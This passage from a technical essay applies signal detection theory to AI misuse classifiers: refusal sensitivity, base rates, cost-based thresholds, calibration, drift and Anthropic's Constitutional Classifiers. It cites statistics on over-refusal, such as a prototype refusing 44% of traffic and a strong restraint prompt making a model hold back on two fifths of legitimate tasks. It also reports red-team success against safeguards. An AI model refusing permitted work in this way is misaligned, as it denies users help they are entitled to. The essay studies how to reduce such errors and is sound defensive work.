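Counting safe help as a non-refusal would be a problem even if every label were right. If a model declines to explain how to make a poison and offers general safety advice instead, its reply is scored as a miss, just as if it had supplied the recipe. If a "refuse" prompt then turns that reply into a flat refusal, the hit rate rises although nobody is any safer. Clarifying questions cause the same problem. "Clarify" prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47% of responses across all the tests, including some on conflicting instructions that weren't used to calculate d'. This may be why "clarify" prompts scored lower on d' than "answer" prompts.

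Gupta and Tanwisuth describe d' as a measure of how well a model's refusals separate safe requests from unsafe ones, not of how well the model recognizes harm. A model might recognize a harmful request and handle it without refusing.

### Prompts that did improve sensitivity

Another experiment suggests that instructions can raise sensitivity if they tell a model what to look for. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and hold back from the other, for example because the instructions contradict each other. A hit meant holding back correctly, and a false alarm meant holding back from a task the agent should have carried out.

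The 17 models tested had d' values from 0.99 to 2.06. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally sensitive, with d' values of 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to go ahead, with a criterion of 0.47 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Liu and colleagues then gave three models two versions of an instruction to show restraint. The mild version allowed the model to ask a question or decline if something was unclear. The strong version listed checks to make before acting, such as whether the request was consistent and whether the tools could do the job, and forbade the model to proceed if any check failed.

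| Model | Instruction | d' | c | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | 0.42 | 9.9% |
| | Strong | 1.90 | 0.24 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | 0.76 | 7.6% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | 0.38 | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 1.80 | 0.40 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | 0.01 | 18.8% |
| | Mild | 1.79 | −0.34 | 29.1% |
| | Strong | 1.77 | −0.65 | 40.7% |

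DeepSeek shows the difference most clearly. The mild and strong instructions moved its criterion to nearly the same place, but only the strong one raised its sensitivity, and it caused fewer false alarms than the mild one. Opus 4.7 gained almost no sensitivity from either instruction. The strong one only made it hold back more often, including on two fifths of the tasks it should have carried out.

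The gains for Gemini and DeepSeek probably somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because Liu and colleagues wrote the strong instruction knowing what kinds of trap were in their test. A developer writing rules against misuse would not know in advance what attackers will try. Still, a list of specific checks seems more likely to improve sensitivity than a general appeal for caution.

### Can a model predict its own refusals?

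The same mathematics can describe how well a model predicts its own behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, how confident they were and how harmful the request was. The models then received each request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and each also appeared in two paraphrases.

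In this experiment, the "signal" is the model's own later refusal. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. A high d' therefore means that the model predicts well which requests it will refuse, though it may still refuse the wrong ones.

| Model | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
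| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama has the second-highest d' but the worst accuracy, because it predicted refusal far too often. If its d' is 3.29, moving the criterion to 0 would make about 95% of its predictions correct. However, the published figures for Llama are slightly inconsistent. Its d' and c imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, but its predictions were right for only 68.7% of the requests it consistently answered, which implies a rate of 30% or more. Either rate indicates a strong bias towards predicting refusal.

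The predictions were much worse for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's d' was 1.78 for requests it consistently answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since unstable behaviour is hard to predict even with good self-knowledge.

Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and concluded that models are rarely truly undecided. That conclusion is weak because each request had only three wordings. The possible refusal rates were therefore 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so almost no request could have fallen between 40% and 60%.

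The definition of refusal also mattered here. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth counted safe help as a non-refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request and help with another. Llama's accuracy barely changed, but it moved from last place to well ahead of GPT-5.2 (79.7% versus 56.8%).

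The confidence ratings may be the most useful part of this study for a misuse classifier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. A developer could accept these highest-rated predictions automatically and send the rest to a reviewer. The same rule would fail with Llama, whose most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time.

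### Temperature is not a threshold

Cacioli's study tested whether temperature, a built-in setting of language models, works like a threshold. To choose each word, a model gives every candidate a raw score, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. The higher the temperature, the more evenly the probability is spread among the candidates. Cacioli predicted that temperature would shift only the criterion, because changing the rewards for each kind of answer has that effect in experiments with people.

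The three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 answers. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence for that answer.

The criterion rose with temperature as predicted, but the AUC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest settings. Cacioli had calculated before the experiment that a change of more than 0.016 would count against the prediction. Higher temperatures spread out the probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, but they also made wrong answers more common. The accuracy of the base version of Llama 3, for example, fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. A rising AUC therefore does not prove that a system has become more capable.

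Cacioli also tested a system prompt that asked for caution. The prompt made two of the models decline 8% to 11% of the questions, but it moved the criterion by no more than 0.11 and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. In these small models, asking for caution mostly made confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up that added a fourth model, reports that the program that marked the first study's answers had missed many correct ones inside longer sentences. Human checkers found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. The first study's comparisons between models are therefore doubtful, including its suggestion that training a model to follow instructions mainly shifts its criterion.

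The new study marked answers more accurately and measured how much information the probabilities carried about correctness. For three of the four models, this hardly changed with temperature while accuracy fell, so the earlier rise in AUC may depend partly on the measure. The new study also weakens the finding that scores always vary more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The slope of the z-transformed ROC was below 1 in every condition of the first study, but it was 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3 in the new study, which used a different method.

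### From refusals to classifier scores

A refusing model has no visible threshold. Each system prompt gives one pair of rates, and Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated their models' ROC curves from d', assuming equal spread. A misuse classifier that produces a score doesn't have this limitation.

The findings about prompts apply most directly to classifiers that are language models following written instructions. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three language models used this way on tasks other than misuse detection, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the prompt said that one of the two answers was risky if wrong, all three models shifted their criterion in the appropriate direction. If a classifier catches more attacks after a developer rewrites its instructions, the developer should therefore suspect a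 change of criterion first.

Temperature affects a classifier differently depending on how it reaches its score. Suppose the classifier reads an exchange and immediately gives a probability that it is harmful, based on the raw scores for "harmful" and "harmless". Raising the temperature pulls every probability towards 50% but keeps the exchanges in the same order. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags fewer exchanges and its sensitivity stays the same, so in this case temperature only shifts the criterion. If the classifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, a different temperature can produce different reasoning, and Cacioli's warning applies.

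The d' values themselves do not carry over to ordinary traffic. XSTest's safe requests are chosen to look dangerous, whereas most people ask an AI service about things that look nothing like misuse. The same classifier could have a d' of 3 on XSTest and a much higher one on ordinary traffic. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty replies that a provider's own safeguards had blocked. Their results for the frontier models therefore describe how the models handled the requests that got through, and do not measure the performance of any classifier that stopped the others.

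## Where should the threshold go when misuse is rare?

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 exchanges with an AI service are harmful, and a classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. These are good rates, and they require a d' of about 4.6, far above classifier A's 2.56. Yet for every 9 harmful exchanges it flags, the classifier also flags about 500 harmless ones, so about 98 of every 100 flags are mistakes (a precision of just under 2%).

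### The arithmetic of rarity

The calculation is easiest with odds. If an exchange has a 1 in 5 chance of being harmful, the odds are 1 to 4. A flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (H / FA)

In the example, H/FA is 1,800 and the odds of misuse before a flag are 1 to 99,999, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 56. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas a false-alarm rate ten times lower would raise it to 15%. For half the flags to be right at the current hit rate, the classifier could flag only 9 in every million harmless exchanges.

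*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson credits the idea behind his approach to earlier work by Matthews. His example is a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of which come from two attempted break-ins. Even if the software detected every break-in, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, and only about 2% at a rate of 0.1%.

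Axelsson worried mainly about the person who receives the alarms. He assumed a security officer could tolerate one false alarm for every real one, but noted that research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggests even this is too optimistic. An officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, even when there are few enough to check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the software useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding.

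A misuse classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a flag raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 57. That chance is high enough to justify a second automated check but far too low to justify banning someone. When refusals are automatic, there is no operator to lose patience with false alarms, but they still affect the 500 users who are refused by mistake.

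### A threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an exchange has a score x. If the classifier lets it pass, the expected loss is the probability that the exchange is harmful, given x, times the loss from a miss. If the classifier flags it, the expected loss is the probability that the exchange is harmless, given x, times the loss from a false alarm. Both losses are measured relative to the correct decision. The classifier should flag the exchange when letting it pass has the higher expected loss.

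The score affects these probabilities through the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve at x. A likelihood ratio of 50 means that harmful exchanges produce this score 50 times as readily as harmless ones do. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds before the score was known gives the odds after it, so the rule becomes: flag the exchange if

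likelihood ratio > (harmless exchanges / harmful exchanges) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is usually written β. With two bell curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold:

t = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, and the second is the criterion c. The threshold rises as misuse becomes rarer and falls as misses become more harmful.

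Suppose a classifier has a d' of 4, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 100,000/10,000, or 10, and t is 2 + 2.30/4, or 2.58. At this threshold the false-alarm rate is 0.5% and the hit rate is 92%. The table shows how the best threshold changes as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best false-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms per million exchanges | Precision |
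|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 61% | 97 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.08% | 80% | 813 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 92% | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.3% | 98% | 22,750 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 7.7% | 99.5% | 77,200 | 0.01% |

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold has a precision of only 0.18%, a tenth of the low figure given at the start. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold catches only 19% of harmful exchanges, because almost any flag would be more likely to hurt a harmless user than to stop a harmful one.

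The same costs can be used to compare classifiers. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful. The study scores each model by

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. Which model is cheapest depends on both. Qwen2.5-32B did best when the two errors counted equally, but OLMo-2-7B did best when harmful content made up 5% or less, although it missed 54% of harmful items, because it raised few false alarms.

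Real misuse is much rarer than 5%. With the base rate and costs of the worked example, a moderator that never flagged anything would have an R of 0.1. None of the six open models in Hu's main comparison gets below 0.15, so each would do more harm than good at its default threshold. (The classifier with a d' of 4 gets to 0.013.) The six models would probably produce fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on these benchmarks, and a developer could also raise their thresholds. But a moderator that performs respectably on a balanced test can still be worse than having no moderator when misuse is rare.

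### When a flag does less damage

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does after flagging a request. Fallback to a weaker model, as in Claude Fable 5, harms a legitimate user less than a refusal does. If fallback makes each false alarm one-tenth as harmful, the optimal β falls from 10 to 1. At the new threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.3%, and the hit rate rises from 92% to 98%.

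The classifier now flags more than four times as many harmless exchanges, but the total burden on legitimate users falls. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of burden, the old threshold imposed 5,000 units per million exchanges. The new threshold produces 22,750 false alarms at 0.1 units each, or 2,275 units. Expected misses also fall, from about 8 in every 10 million exchanges to about 2. A developer who softened the consequence without moving the threshold would reduce the burden but not the number of misses.

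A milder response may also stop less harm. If the weaker model still gives attackers some useful help, catching them is worth less. If switching to it prevents only 80% of the harm that a refusal would, β is 1.25 instead of 1, and the best point is 2.0% false alarms and 97% hits, so the conclusion hardly changes. It would change if the weaker model were nearly as dangerous as the stronger one.

The same reasoning supports several thresholds on one score. A developer might send an exchange for further checks at a low score, refuse it at a higher one and act against the account only at a very high one. If a wrongful account ban is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the first row of the table applies to bans, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

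### The same problem at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) faced this choice earlier. It gives passengers a risk score before they fly and sends some of those who appear low-risk through quicker screening. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report funded by the Department of Homeland Security, Scurich, John and Burns work out where to set the cut-off for quicker screening.

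They call a passenger "positive" if the system selects them as low-risk, which reverses the usual names of the errors. Their false positive, a risky passenger in the quick lane, corresponds to a miss by a misuse classifier, and their false negative, a low-risk passenger in the slow lane, corresponds to a false alarm. Apart from this, their formula for β is the same as the one above.

The odds are easy to invert by mistake, as the report's example shows. It gives β as 1 when wrongly trusting a risky passenger is three times as bad as delaying a low-risk one and 25% of passengers are low-risk. The report's formula actually gives 3 × (75/25), or 9, for those values, and would give 1 if 75% of passengers were low-risk.

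Scurich and colleagues also calculated the loss from putting the threshold in the wrong place. This loss rises more steeply when d' is 2 or 3 than when it is 0.5 or 1, so a developer with a good classifier has more to lose from a poorly chosen threshold.

Their survey of other tests suggests that a d' of 4 is ambitious. They list values of 0.8 for eyewitness identification, 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test, and note that values of 3 or more are rare. With a d' of 2 and the worked example's base rate and costs, the best threshold catches only 44% of harmful exchanges and flags 1.6% of harmless ones.

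Instead of using a fixed cut-off, the TSA gives passengers with better scores a higher chance of quick screening but no guarantee, so that an attacker cannot count on it. If d' is 3, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and there are as many risky passengers as low-risk ones, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubles the expected loss from errors, from 0.07 to 0.13 per passenger. Randomness would probably not be worth the extra errors in a misuse classifier, because someone whose request fails can easily send it again. If the classifier flagged a borderline request half the time at random, most attackers would get through within two or three attempts, unless repeated flags led to action against the account.

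### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

A developer can avoid stating how bad each kind of error is by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate and then catching as many harmful exchanges as possible at that rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They proved that a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches at least as many harmful exchanges as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. This approach and the one that weighs the errors therefore both use a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and differ only in how they place it.

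To set the threshold, the developer scores a large set of harmless exchanges and picks the value that only the permitted share exceeds. For 10,000 harmless exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this threshold as a quantile of the harmless scores. Setting it requires no examples of misuse, but the developer needs some to measure the resulting hit rate.

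Developers have good reasons to prefer this approach. They have plenty of harmless traffic on which to measure false alarms, but the base rate is hard to estimate because undetected misuse is missing from the records. The expected harm from a miss is even harder to estimate. Most people who get help with a dangerous question would never cause a catastrophe, and nobody can say with confidence how many would. If the developer knows the expected harm only to within a factor of 1,000, the best false-alarm rate in the table could be anywhere from 0.08% to 7.7%.

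Choosing a fixed false-alarm rate still involves a judgement about costs, but a less visible one. Suppose a developer with a d' of 4 and a base rate of 1 in 100,000 chooses a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate that Anthropic's researchers used to calibrate their exchange classifier. By the formula for β, this is the best choice only if a miss costs about 1,300 times as much as a false alarm. If the base rate is really 1 in 1,000,000, the implied ratio is about 13,000. Scurich and colleagues call the trade-off between misses and false alarms "an inherently subjective value judgment" and warn that existing practice in aviation security rests on implicit assumptions that some of the people affected might not accept.

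Defenders of fixed false-alarm rates can reply that inventing a number for the harm of a catastrophe would only make the judgement look more precise than it is, while a false-alarm rate is a promise to users that outsiders can check. The developer can also calculate afterwards, for several plausible base rates, how many false alarms the threshold implies are as bad as one miss, and ask whether that number is reasonable. This reply seems right for choosing a first threshold, when the base rate and the harm from each kind of error are mostly guesses. It is weaker when a developer applies one rate to very different kinds of misuse. If bioweapon and spam requests are equally common and equally easy to detect, using a 0.1% false-alarm rate for both implies that missing one is about as bad as missing the other.

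If the false-alarm rate is fixed, a better classifier also catches more misuse but flags legitimate users just as often. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, raising d' from 3 to 5 raises hits from 46% to 97%. Under the cost rule, when a miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, the same improvement raises hits from 77% to 98% and cuts false alarms from 1.2% to 0.15%.

A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch misuse. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate when the developer sets the threshold on independent harmless examples, but notes that this alone doesn't limit misses. The proven limit can also be far above the target rate. With 5,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 2%.

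For airport screening, Scurich and colleagues instead find it natural to limit the dangerous error, which is letting a risky passenger into the quick lane, and accept whatever delays result. With a d' of 2, limiting that error to 1% of risky passengers sends more than 60% of low-risk passengers to standard screening. That is tolerable because standard screening is only slower. A misuse classifier can use the same approach when a flag only triggers another automated check, but few services could refuse more than half of their legitimate requests.

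### What a score of 0.8 means

Many classifiers give scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities. If they really are probabilities, the cost rule becomes simpler: flag an exchange if its probability of harm is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

When a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, this threshold is about 0.0001, or 0.01%. The formula omits the base rate because a true probability of harm already accounts for it. The usual default threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

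A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the exchanges it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration is separate from sensitivity. A classifier that gave every exchange a score equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It is also possible for a classifier to rank every harmful exchange above every harmless one and still give badly wrong probabilities.

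All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Hu sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. Hu then corrected each model by dividing its log odds by a single number, called the temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, the temperature was 9, which turns a stated 99% into about 62%. The correction cut the average gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on items that Hu had not used to fit it, but it changed no decisions at the default threshold.

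A calibrated score is accurate only at the base rate used to calibrate it. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful. In traffic where 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a score of 0.8 calibrated on such a test corresponds to odds of 4 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1 in 25,000. A developer can correct for the base rate by multiplying the odds or, equivalently, by moving the threshold. On the balanced scale, the right threshold is 10/11, or 0.91, when β is 10, and 0.5 when β is 1. The usual default of 0.5 is therefore right for the milder consequence in the earlier example.

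Good classifiers are not always well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested models built to detect harmful content and found that two of the strongest, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence scores. The study also counted the errors that a model made with more than 90% confidence, which are the errors that matter most for a strict threshold.

Rescaling a classifier's scores cannot fix the error when a safe item confidently scores above true cases of misuse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to detect unsafe text and had it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Raising the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms reduced the hit rate to 13.8%. Without written reasoning, the hit rate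 at the same false alarm rate was 40.0%.

Reasoning improved overall accuracy but pushed scores towards 0 and 1, even when they were wrong. One harmless request asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The model's estimated probability that the request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as its written reasoning moved on to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. When many harmless requests score 0.99, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most real misuse.

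### Why thresholds drift

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while harmless traffic resembles the exchanges the developer used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals and a simpler text-based one. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied it to real users' prompts. The false-alarm rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

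The curated set had only 200 prompts, but its size was not the main problem, because MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of real ones. With a larger sample of real prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the average hit rate fell from 97% to 57% on one model and from 93% to 74% on another. The hit rate fell because the original threshold was too low for real traffic and had to be raised, not because the detector had become less sensitive.

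*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity safeguards for AI agents, reports an even sharper failure. Its calibrated thresholds produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, but on new kinds of legitimate task they flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, raising the threshold to the calibrated value had also cut hits from 11 of 19 to 1. The new tasks differed in both wording and source format, so the results don't show which change caused the false alarms.

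Small changes in who uses a service can have the same effect. In the earlier example, one in 200 harmless exchanges was like a toxicologist's, which raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.33%. Doubling that share to one in 100 would raise the rate to about 0.56%. A new product feature that lets the model read users' files could raise the rate in the same way.

Resetting the threshold is the right remedy when only the harmless scores have shifted upwards, but it does not help when new data make harmful and harmless exchanges harder to distinguish. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one detector's hit rate fell from 74% on data like its training set to 34% on new data. Each hit rate came from that data set's own ROC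 curve, so the decline reflects lower sensitivity and not a misplaced threshold. The 74% figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from a test set with only 40 harmless prompts, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

The base rate can also change. A rise in attacks leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged but lowers the best threshold, because each flag is more likely to be correct. Scurich and colleagues expect the share of low-risk passengers to vary by airport and over time, so they recommend recalculating the cut-off to match. They also accept small departures from the best threshold when the burden of constant adjustment would outweigh the benefit. For a misuse classifier, a tenfold error in the base rate moves the threshold by 2.3/d', or 0.58 when d' is 4, so small fluctuations matter little.

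### Different thresholds for different domains and users

The cost rule supports separate thresholds for types of misuse that differ in base rates, consequences of errors or classifier scores. Requests for help with a biological weapon should have a much lower threshold than requests for misleading product reviews, provided the classifier recognizes both about equally well, because only a missed weapons request could contribute to many deaths. A single threshold on a general "harm" score would either miss too many weapons requests or flag too many review requests.

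Differences between users are harder to handle. Suppose toxicologists' harmless exchanges average a score of 2 instead of 0, because their work resembles misuse, while harmful exchanges still average 4, so d' within this group is only 2. The threshold of 2.58 that flags 0.5% of ordinary exchanges would flag 28% of toxicologists' harmless ones. With the same base rate and costs as before, the best threshold for toxicologists is 4.15, which flags 1.6% of their harmless exchanges and catches 44% of the harmful ones.

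If the developer has also verified these users' identities and employers, misuse among them may be even rarer. At a tenth of the previous base rate, the best threshold catches fewer than 10% of harmful exchanges, so the rule nearly exempts the group from the classifier. Airports do something similar for travellers who enrol in a trusted programme and supply information about themselves.

A higher threshold for one group gives attackers a reason to get into it. They could steal a verified account or pose as researchers, which would raise the base rate of misuse in the group and undo the reason for the higher threshold. Separate thresholds are most defensible when membership is hard to fake and the developer keeps checking for misuse within the group. If a user merely claims in a prompt to be a toxicologist, that should count for very little, since anyone can type it.

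## How have developers lowered misses and false alarms together?

In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no red-teamer got past the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers to obtain detailed answers to all ten test questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it unusable. Raising the thresholds would have reduced these refusals but let more attacks through, so Anthropic needed higher sensitivity to reduce both errors.

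*Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, describes two later versions. The first, trained on the same subjects as the prototype, refused about 1.74% of traffic and let fewer attacks succeed than the prototype had on a sample of the red-teamers' requests. If nearly all the refused traffic was harmless, the drop from the prototype's 44% refusal rate to 1.74% would raise d' by about 2, even if the hit rate had not changed. The true improvement may be smaller, because the red-teamers had aimed their attacks at the prototype and never searched for the new version's weak points.

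The better-known figure, a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, comes from the other version, which had the narrower task of detecting chemical-weapons content. That version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers.

### What improved the scores

Anthropic's researchers tested several changes while holding false alarms at fixed limits, so any rise in the hit rate had to come from greater sensitivity. Larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, as did classifiers trained on more data or on data reworded and translated in more ways.

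Describing harmless content mattered as much as describing harmful content. The first constitution said little about what was permitted. The new one listed dozens of harmless subjects, such as the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and batteries, and a language model wrote training examples for each. Including these examples improved robustness by more than 40%. They lower the scores of harmless chemistry questions, so the developer can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without flagging more harmless questions.

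Some "benign" requests generated by automated red-teaming made the classifiers worse. They were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the distinction, so the researchers left them out. Classifiers also did better when they started from a model with no safety training. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may already treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

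### How Anthropic set the thresholds

The 2025 system had one threshold for the request classifier and one for the answer classifier. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach with three limits instead of one. The false alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, and it could not exceed 5% on single-turn WildChat requests.

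In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues held most of their classifiers to the single limit mentioned earlier, 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The first stage of their two-stage cascade has a much looser threshold because it only escalates exchanges to the second. But the second stage never sees exchanges that the first doesn't escalate, so the cascade can't catch more harmful exchanges than its first stage does.

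### Four systems compared

The 2026 paper compares four systems, each meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first has separate request and answer classifiers, like the 2025 system, but it is a newer implementation and refused 0.073% of production traffic. That rate is a fairer baseline than the 2025 system's 0.38%, because the 2025 system was trained differently and had a different target. The second system uses one classifier that reads the whole exchange. The third is a cascade of two such classifiers, a small one and a larger one.

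In the fourth, a linear probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, a separate language model trained for the job. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. Anthropic ran this system for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without blocking it. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated.

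In the red-team results, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
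| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest case of both errors falling is the change from the first system to the second, when refusals and the rate of serious vulnerabilities each dropped by about half. The researchers made the exchange classifier without special training, by giving a request classifier the answer to read as well. This increased the computation required by half.

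The cascade then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 while barely changing either error rate. Part of this saving came from sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, but much of it came from newer models and a more efficient set-up, since the updated larger classifier alone already cost a third as much as before.

The final system refuses more traffic than the cascade, 0.050% against 0.036%, but it uses an eighth of the compute and did better in red-teaming. The red-team result is weak evidence of a difference, because testers found one vulnerability where the cascade's rate would predict about 1.7. The final system may just have a lower threshold. If so, the rise in refusals corresponds to a shift of only 0.09 standard deviations, which would reduce a miss rate of 10% to about 8.5%. Some of the gap in refusals may also reflect differences in traffic, since the systems guarded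 different models at different times.

A more controlled test used about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, with every classifier's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe came close to the external classifier, letting about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Combining the two worked substantially better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the same exchanges as the test, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

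The probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe for one of Google's open models uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small external classifier.

### The mathematics of combining two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers score the same exchanges, and each score is measured in standard deviations from that classifier's average for harmless exchanges. Harmful exchanges average d₁ on the first classifier and d₂ on the second. In a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights w₁ and w₂, the harmful and harmless averages differ by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂.

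The sum also has its own spread. If the classifiers' errors are independent, so that an unusually high score from one says nothing about the other's score for exchanges of the same kind, their variances add. The standard deviation of the sum is then √(w₁² + w₂²), and the sensitivity is

d' = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

This is largest when the weights are proportional to d₁ and d₂, which gives

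d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

If two classifiers each have a d' of 3 and their errors are independent, adding their scores gives a combined d' of 4.24. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this raises the hit rate from 46% to 88%. The signal doubles, but the noise grows only by a factor of √2 because the two errors often partly cancel.

Errors that are correlated cancel less. If the correlation between them is ρ, the best possible d' becomes

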